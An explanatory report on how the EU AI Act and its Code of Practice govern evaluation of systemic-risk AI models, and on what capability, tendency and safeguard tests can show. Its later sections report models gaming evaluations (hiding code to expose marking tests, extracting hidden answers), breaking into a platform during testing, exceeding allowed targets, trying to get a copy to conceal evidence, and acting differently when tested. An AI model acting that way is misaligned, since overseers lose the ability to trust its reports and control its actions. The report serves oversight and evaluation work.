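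The lack of penalties is not surprising, because less than three months had passed since the first requests and the Commission had said that it preferred dialogue. Some observers wanted faster action. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces pressure in the other direction. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

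### Whether the AI Office can check what companies declare

These powers help only if the AI Office can tell whether a company's answers are true. In November three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to develop ways to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

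The official staff figures give the objection some support. A Commission official told Soares in July that 34 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If about ten companies received the safety questions, the safety team has fewer than four people per company. Fortune described 38 extra people as joining when enforcement began, but by this account they were still a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

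The Commission can have outside experts evaluate a model instead of relying on its own staff or on companies' word. It can appoint members of the scientific panel, keep a standing list of other experts, or buy the work through public procurement. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure test environments in September so that it could examine the most advanced models itself. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints against its provider.

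The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be safe. That gives companies a reason to answer carefully, but the threat is weaker if the Office cannot independently detect a false answer.

If a company reports that its model failed a test of hacking skills, the Office can obtain access to the model and repeat the test. The amount of computation used in training is harder to verify, because the training is over and the evidence is in the company's records. The Office can ask for those records, but Articles 91 to 93 don't mention searching a provider's premises or questioning its staff. According to Mondaq, the Office can do both when it investigates the AI systems under its exclusive supervision.

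Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes a problem that more staff and better access would not solve. Providers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. For example, when OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could do the task but declined. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. But another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for a similar model.

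Repeating OpenAI's test would show whether the company had reported its score correctly, but not whether it had chosen the right way to count. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that providers explain their choice at each point. The Office could then compare companies and question the outliers, although the companies would still make the choices.

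## What the required evaluation consists of

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their systemic-risk models, but it lets them make choices such as how to count refusals. Providers run these tests themselves, separately from any that the AI Office may run. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security contains 40 pages of procedures and deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Only companies that have signed the chapter have promised to follow it.

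### Where the word "before" comes from

*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. Separately, providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use.

An evaluation tests the model, for example by checking whether it can break into a test network. A risk assessment uses the results to judge how much harm the model could do, which also depends on who can get hold of it and how well their potential victims can defend themselves.

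Neither duty has a deadline. The timing comes from recital 114, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, which says providers should carry out the necessary evaluations "in particular" before they first place a model on the market. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't add a duty to it. The words "in particular" also leave room for evaluations at other times, and the recital calls for continuous risk assessment over the model's whole life.

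A court could still read Article 55 itself as requiring testing before release, because a provider can hardly reduce the risks of placing a model on the market if it only starts looking for them afterwards. A company that released a model without any testing would probably break the law, but the article doesn't specify how much of the testing must happen before release.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when more people get access.

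The "standardised protocols" in Article 55 are still mostly missing. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, wrote in February that European standards bodies were working mainly on high-risk systems, and that methods for evaluating general-purpose models were advancing faster than formal standards. In the meantime, the Code requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. A company therefore can't defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too. However, the Code does not list approved tests.

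### The framework and the choice of risks

A signatory's first document is its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The company explains when it will run the lighter tests, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a framework template with example wording and blanks for the company to fill in.

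In one required entry, the company must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside parties, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. Because the entry asks for "whether", a company can answer that no government has any influence.

The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and no later than two weeks before release. Confirming it means getting the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve it.

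The company next identifies the risks it will assess. Four are compulsory for every systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
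- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. The company decides which of these other risks are systemic for its model. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but discrimination is not one of the Code's four compulsory risks. A company could therefore conclude that its model's bias is not a systemic risk and leave it out of the full assessment, though it would have to describe in its Model Report how it identified risks.

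For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and then evaluates the model. The Code suggests methods such as question sets, simulated tasks, adversarial testing and "human uplift" studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. The evaluation must also include open-ended testing to look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted.

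Risk modelling connects the results to the scenarios. The company traces the steps from the model to the harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical".

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

A signatory must write its criteria for acceptable risk into the framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability, the model improves later, or attackers get around the safeguards.

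The Code lets each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could measure the same ability and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Writing the criteria down in advance imposes some discipline, because a company that moves a threshold after a bad result must record the change and its reasons and send the updated framework to the AI Office, which can ask why.

A signatory may release a model, or continue developing or using it, only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code therefore forbids the release of a model that fails the assessment, but the company makes that assessment itself.

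The safeguards include protection against theft, because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's filters. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing cyberattack infrastructure.

Several people in the company share responsibility for these steps. In the arrangement that Samwald and colleagues treat as sufficient, the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and must not also run research or products. A board committee oversees them all, and an internal audit team checks that the process works. The Code doesn't specify who makes the final decision on release, but the Model Report must describe how the company made it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility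 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

The Model Report explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. It contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, a description of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office see what the company counted as a success. The report also describes the safeguards and their limitations, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

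The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may delay the report by up to 15 business days to make a launch easier, provided that the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any information the Office needs about material changes in the risk landscape, but it need not contain the test results. The Office may therefore first see those results three weeks after customers have started using the model, which would be impossible if it had to approve the release.

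The table gives the main steps for a signatory in order.

| Step or document | Who decides or acts | Deadline | Permitted delay or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Provider | Two weeks after the model meets the condition for classification, or the provider learns that it will | None |
| Framework | Provider's own governing bodies | Four weeks after the notice or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | None |
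| Framework sent to the AI Office | Provider | Five business days after confirmation | None |
| Full risk assessment | Provider, with external evaluators | Before release | Provider may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate |
| Decision to release | Provider | Once it has judged the risks acceptable | None |
| Model Report sent to the AI Office | Provider | By the time of release | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
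| Regular update of the Model Report | Provider | At least every six months, for its most capable models | No update if the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than a comparable safe one |

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must repeat the assessment before releasing the change. If its model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send the AI Office a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

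The public sees less than the Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Quality requirements for the tests

The Code sets stricter standards for the tests in the full assessment than for the lighter ones. The results of a full-assessment test must be accurate under the test conditions (internal validity) and a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity). Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the test.

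The requirements on elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, are especially important because weak effort makes a model look safer than it is. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately performing badly ("sandbagging"). The testers' efforts must at least match those of the people who might misuse the model in the company's scenarios. The tests must also reflect the model's expected use, including the tools and supporting software it will have.

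Something as simple as the number of attempts can change a result considerably. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41,

or 41 per cent. A real attacker can usually try more than once, so a test that allows a single attempt may understate the danger. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practice of eight developers with the Code's requirements, records chemical and biological tests scored over five attempts, and cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model may process.

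Evaluators also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its raw outputs before it selects a word, and its written reasoning. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request shows little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

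- a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated tests, and engineers to fix faults that would make the model look less capable.

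The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a company could argue that a familiar test needs less, but a few days of testing would be harder to defend for a new and much more capable model.

### Independent external evaluators

The Code normally requires qualified independent outsiders, as well as the company itself, to evaluate the model for each systemic risk. The company must give the outsiders adequate access, information and time. This goes further than the Act, whose preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

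An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and the company does not control its conclusions. It must also have expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company can do without external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The company must also know the reference model well, so it will usually pick one of its own. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, since it will usually score higher than its predecessors, but a smaller and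 cheaper version of an existing model might.

A weakness of this exception is that a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The only protection is a general condition that the company have no reasonable grounds to consider the older model's risks unacceptable.

A company may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early but could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't need the AI Office's permission to use either exception, but it must justify its choice in the Model Report. Christoph warned that few qualified evaluators exist, so companies may have good reason to use this exception.

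The AI Office has been trying to define which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. In June 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on 15 July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office proposed a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants responded positively but also raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

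Financial independence is hard to define because a company may pay the evaluator that tests its model. An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one, but a small firm with a single large client may not. The Office answered the participants' points in a written report on 21 October, but said its views may change. The workshop therefore produced a provisional way of judging evaluators, and companies still choose their own evaluators. Christoph had called for an accreditation route that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

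After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days.

### A cyber-offence assessment from start to finish

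Suppose the American company that plans to release its model on 1 July 2027 has signed the Code, and that this is its first systemic-risk model. The thresholds and results in this example are invented.

The company notifies the Commission on 15 February, so it must confirm its framework by 15 March, two weeks after training starts, and send it to the AI Office within five business days, by 22 March. To measure the risk of cyber offence, it builds 50 simulated company networks and counts how many the model can take over without human help. The framework defines three tiers:

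- **Tier 1, below 20 per cent:** the company may release the model with its ordinary safeguards.
- **Tier 2, from 20 to below 60 per cent:** the company may release the model only if extra safeguards keep the success rate below 5 per cent for ordinary customers.
- **Tier 3, 60 per cent or more:** the company will not release the model.

As a safety margin, the company acts once a result reaches three quarters of a threshold. It therefore treats a result of 15 per cent as tier 2 and 45 per cent as tier 3, and the safeguards must keep the success rate below 3.75 per cent.

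In the main scenario, a small criminal group with little technical skill buys access to the model and uses it to lock hospitals out of their files for ransom. In its risk modelling, the company traces the steps of the attack, from opening an account and getting past the safeguards to breaking into the network and spreading through it. The group lacks the skill for the last two steps, so the company tests whether the model can do them for the group.

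On 29 March, when training passes 10^25 operations, the model takes over 2 of the 50 networks (4 per cent) in a short automated test. The full evaluation runs for 20 weekdays, from 19 April to 14 May. The testers use a version of the model without refusal training and give it hacking tools that the criminals could buy. With one attempt per network, it takes over 9 networks (18 per cent). With five attempts, it takes over 14 (28 per cent). An independent evaluator with better supporting software gets it to take over 17 (34 per cent).

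The company uses the highest figure, which puts the model in tier 2. Because of the safety margin, the 18 per cent result would also have put it there. Without extra safeguards, the company estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance each year of an attack causing €100 million to €500 million in damage. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives an expected annual loss of €10 million to €100 million. Under its own framework, the company is not allowed to release the model without extra safeguards.

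The company adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour, and reserves some security functions for customers whose identity it has checked. From 17 May to 11 June, the company and the outside evaluator repeat the assessment and try to get around the new safeguards. They take over one network, or 2 per cent. The company now puts the annual chance of a serious attack at 1 to 2 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to between €1 million and €10 million.

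On 14 June the responsible executives decide that the risk of cyber offence is acceptable. They have reached the same conclusion on the other systemic risks, so the company may release the model. It sends its Model Report to the AI Office on 15 June. The Code would have allowed it to wait until 1 July, or until 22 July with an interim report, leaving aside public holidays.

Experts at the AI Office could object that one success in 50 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, since a model with a true rate of 8 per cent would succeed once or not at all in about one in twelve such tests. They could also ask why the company considers 5 per cent acceptable. If another signatory had started tier 2 at 50 per cent, with the same safety margin, the same model would have stayed in tier 1, and the signatory could have released it without the extra safeguards. The Office would then have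 to argue that the threshold itself was inappropriate.

### Signatories and other providers

The Code opened with 26 signatories in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. The Commission had listed 28 in April, but none of the eight no longer on the list is a major AI developer. The 21 are four large technology companies (Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft), six well-known AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs), and WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. A signature doesn't mean that a company has a systemic-risk model.

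Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* dates its announcement to 18 July 2025, and according to Kroet the company argued that the Code restricts innovation. In July 2026, Meta signed a different code on labelling AI-generated content, which is unrelated to evaluating systemic risks. Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) presented this as part of the company's existing work on such labels. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, though that doesn't show that they formally refused.

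Companies that haven't signed the Code must still meet every duty in Article 55, and their technical documentation under Article 53 must include their testing process and results. But the Act doesn't require them to write a Model Report, use external evaluators or follow the Code's timetable.

Companies that don't sign the code of practice could, for example, rely on a large internal team and publish their test methods so that others can repeat the tests, but Article 55(2) would require them to show the Commission that this was adequate. UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had announced stricter controls for these companies.

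Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of compliance, though the same law firm wrote that it should. Article 55 gives that presumption only to companies that comply with harmonised standards, so the Commission may find a signatory's evaluation inadequate even if the company met every deadline in the Code.

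## What a test result can and cannot establish

A provider can meet every deadline in the Code and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. Suppose it reports that its model failed a hacking exercise, followed its instructions in a thousand trial runs and refused every dangerous request. These findings concern different things, and even together they don't prove the model is safe.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

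A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests on Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers gave the model access to simulated company networks and told it to attack them. They were testing whether it could carry out an attack, not whether it would start one unprompted.

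A tendency test measures what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and count how often it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the finished product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time.

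In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the filters, refusals and account checks that a provider puts between a capable model and its users. In the invented example of the American company, the model took over 17 of 50 networks when it had no refusal training, but only one after the company added its safeguards.

Which of these tests matters depends on the risk. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs a capable model and a way past its safeguards, and the model's good behaviour towards honest customers does not stop him. The risk of losing control of a model depends more on its capability and tendencies, because the danger comes from what the model does without being asked.

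In principle, a capability test alone could establish that a model doesn't pose a particular risk. A model that can't break into a network is no danger to networks, whatever its tendencies and however weak its filters. METR (2026) focused on capabilities for a similar reason when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It considered capabilities a more important limit than tendencies on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expected tendencies to matter more as models improve. But it is hard to prove that a model can't do something.

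### Why a failed attempt proves little

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out, for example because they gave the model too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions.

AISI met this problem when it tested Mythos Preview. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

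A limit on computation can have the same effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks in which each model can process at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the testers removed the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the scores understate what the models can do.

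GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results, which the foundation published on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people.

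In the lower-scoring set-up, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself. In the other, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories into summaries. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Astra scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent when both set-ups used the highest setting. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000, than the 62.7 per cent run, at about $26,000. The lowest score in the comparison was 17.5 per cent, so a tester who had tried only that combination of set-up and effort setting would have recorded less than a fifth of the model's best score.

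ARC Prize uses the minimal set-up to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A safety assessment usually needs the second result, because customers and attackers will have those features too.

In July 2026 OpenAI found a similar gap in its own model's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official set-up. That set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each time. After OpenAI changed these two settings, the score rose to 38.3 per cent.

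OpenAI investigated because a low score made its model look bad. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score benefits the provider by letting it release the model with fewer safeguards. The provider then has less reason to check whether a setting caused the low score, which is one justification for the Code's strict rules on elicitation.

Successes also depend on the test conditions. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its success therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but not that it could take over a well-defended one. In a related argument noted by Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is a good reason not to infer damage directly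 from a score. It is weaker evidence about capability, because attackers may need time to put a new tool to use and the product's safeguards may have stopped some of them.

### What a clean record rules out

In tests of a model's tendencies or safeguards, the reassuring result is a series in which nothing goes wrong. How much this result proves depends on the number of tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of all cases, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that testers see no misbehaviour in n runs is

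(1 − p)^n.

To find out how bad the model could be without the testers noticing, set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would be clean. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence.

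After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. If people then use the model ten million times, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million clean runs.

The meaning of Astra's 0 per cent therefore depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. If it ran the test fifty times without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. With 1,000 clean runs, it could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Fifty runs would be easily enough to show an improvement, because a model that oversteps 48 per cent of the time would almost never produce fifty clean runs in a row. A provider needs far more evidence to show that a new model hardly ever misbehaves than to show that it misbehaves less often than an earlier one.

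The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company runs 50 tasks 20 times each and the model always handles a given task the same way, the 1,000 runs provide only 50 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.3 per cent to 6 per cent.

The runs must also resemble real use, which is difficult when nobody knows all the uses in advance. Models can recognise tests and act differently in them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, though that alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed.

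Tests of safeguards are especially unlike real use. Attackers search for a request that works instead of choosing requests at random, then use it repeatedly and pass it on. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of the requests in a test may therefore offer little protection against someone who has found one that gets through. Testing a safeguard needs skilled people who search for weaknesses, and a large number of automated requests is a poor substitute.

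### How the scoring rule changes the result

After the runs are over, testers still have to decide what counts as a success. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, and METR faced a harder choice with GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that METR would use for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

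The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not the neutral compromise it appears to be. If a provider had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, the same test runs could have put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below that threshold.

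How to score cheating depends on the risk being assessed. Cheating should count as failure if the concern is that a model could take over a researcher's work, since the employer would get nothing usable. But if the concern is hacking, a model that breaks into the marking system has shown a relevant skill. The cheating is also evidence about the model's tendencies, although METR set out to measure its capabilities.

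METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in model capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was reasonable, but it made an independent evaluation partly dependent on the developer's own numbers.

### Tests that contain mistakes

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, was for some time a standard measure of how well models write software. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests.

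OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers checked each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and a further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

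OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed, so the flaw rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the total. A programmer who solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so part of their shortfall from full marks was due to defects in the test.

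The audit also found an error that raises scores. The problems are public, and models had seen some of them during training. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the benchmark, all three reproduced the original fix or the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. This error and the one that lowers scores may not cancel out.

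OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed some of the broken ones, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

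These are tests of ordinary programming, but OpenAI uses such evaluations in decisions about safety and deployment, and has warned that flawed ones can misrepresent a safety case. Questions from tests for dangerous abilities may be less likely to leak into training data, since developers can keep them secret, but this also means that fewer outsiders can find the mistakes.

### New versions and late results

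A test result applies to the version tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. No model had completed it before. AISI later received a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, a gap of at least three successes would occur in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. The first result alone is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

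The newer version also completed the simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. Together, the two exercises make a real improvement more plausible. AISI concluded that estimates of a model's capabilities can change meaningfully when a later version is tested. A company that follows the Code may therefore need to test a new version to find out whether the change is big enough to require a new assessment.

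Some of the most informative studies take so long that newer models have overtaken the ones they tested by the time the results appear. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, and the trial examined whether this ability would help beginners in a real laboratory.

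In a randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI models, while 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the effect of AI is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval running from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of the tasks. When Hong and colleagues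 pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the data were also compatible with a small reduction.

The trial usefully corrects the written tests, which would have suggested a much larger effect. But it ended on 22 August 2025, and the researchers published the results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which would roughly triple it in eight months. Models' practical help in a biology laboratory may improve much more slowly, but the trial can't show how useful the models of 2026 would be there.

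### What testing has caught

Evaluation is still useful. Before the release of Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, which gave governments and companies a reason to strengthen their defences. AISI published the finding with advice on security updates, access controls and logging.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat during testing, and OpenAI told METR about other incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, a result like Astra's 0 per cent is good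 news only if OpenAI can also rule out that the model has become better at hiding what it does.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says testing has changed what companies do. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Their caution was right, because failing to find a dangerous capability in a test does little to prove that the model lacks it. The report also concludes that reliable pre-release testing has become harder, partly because models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

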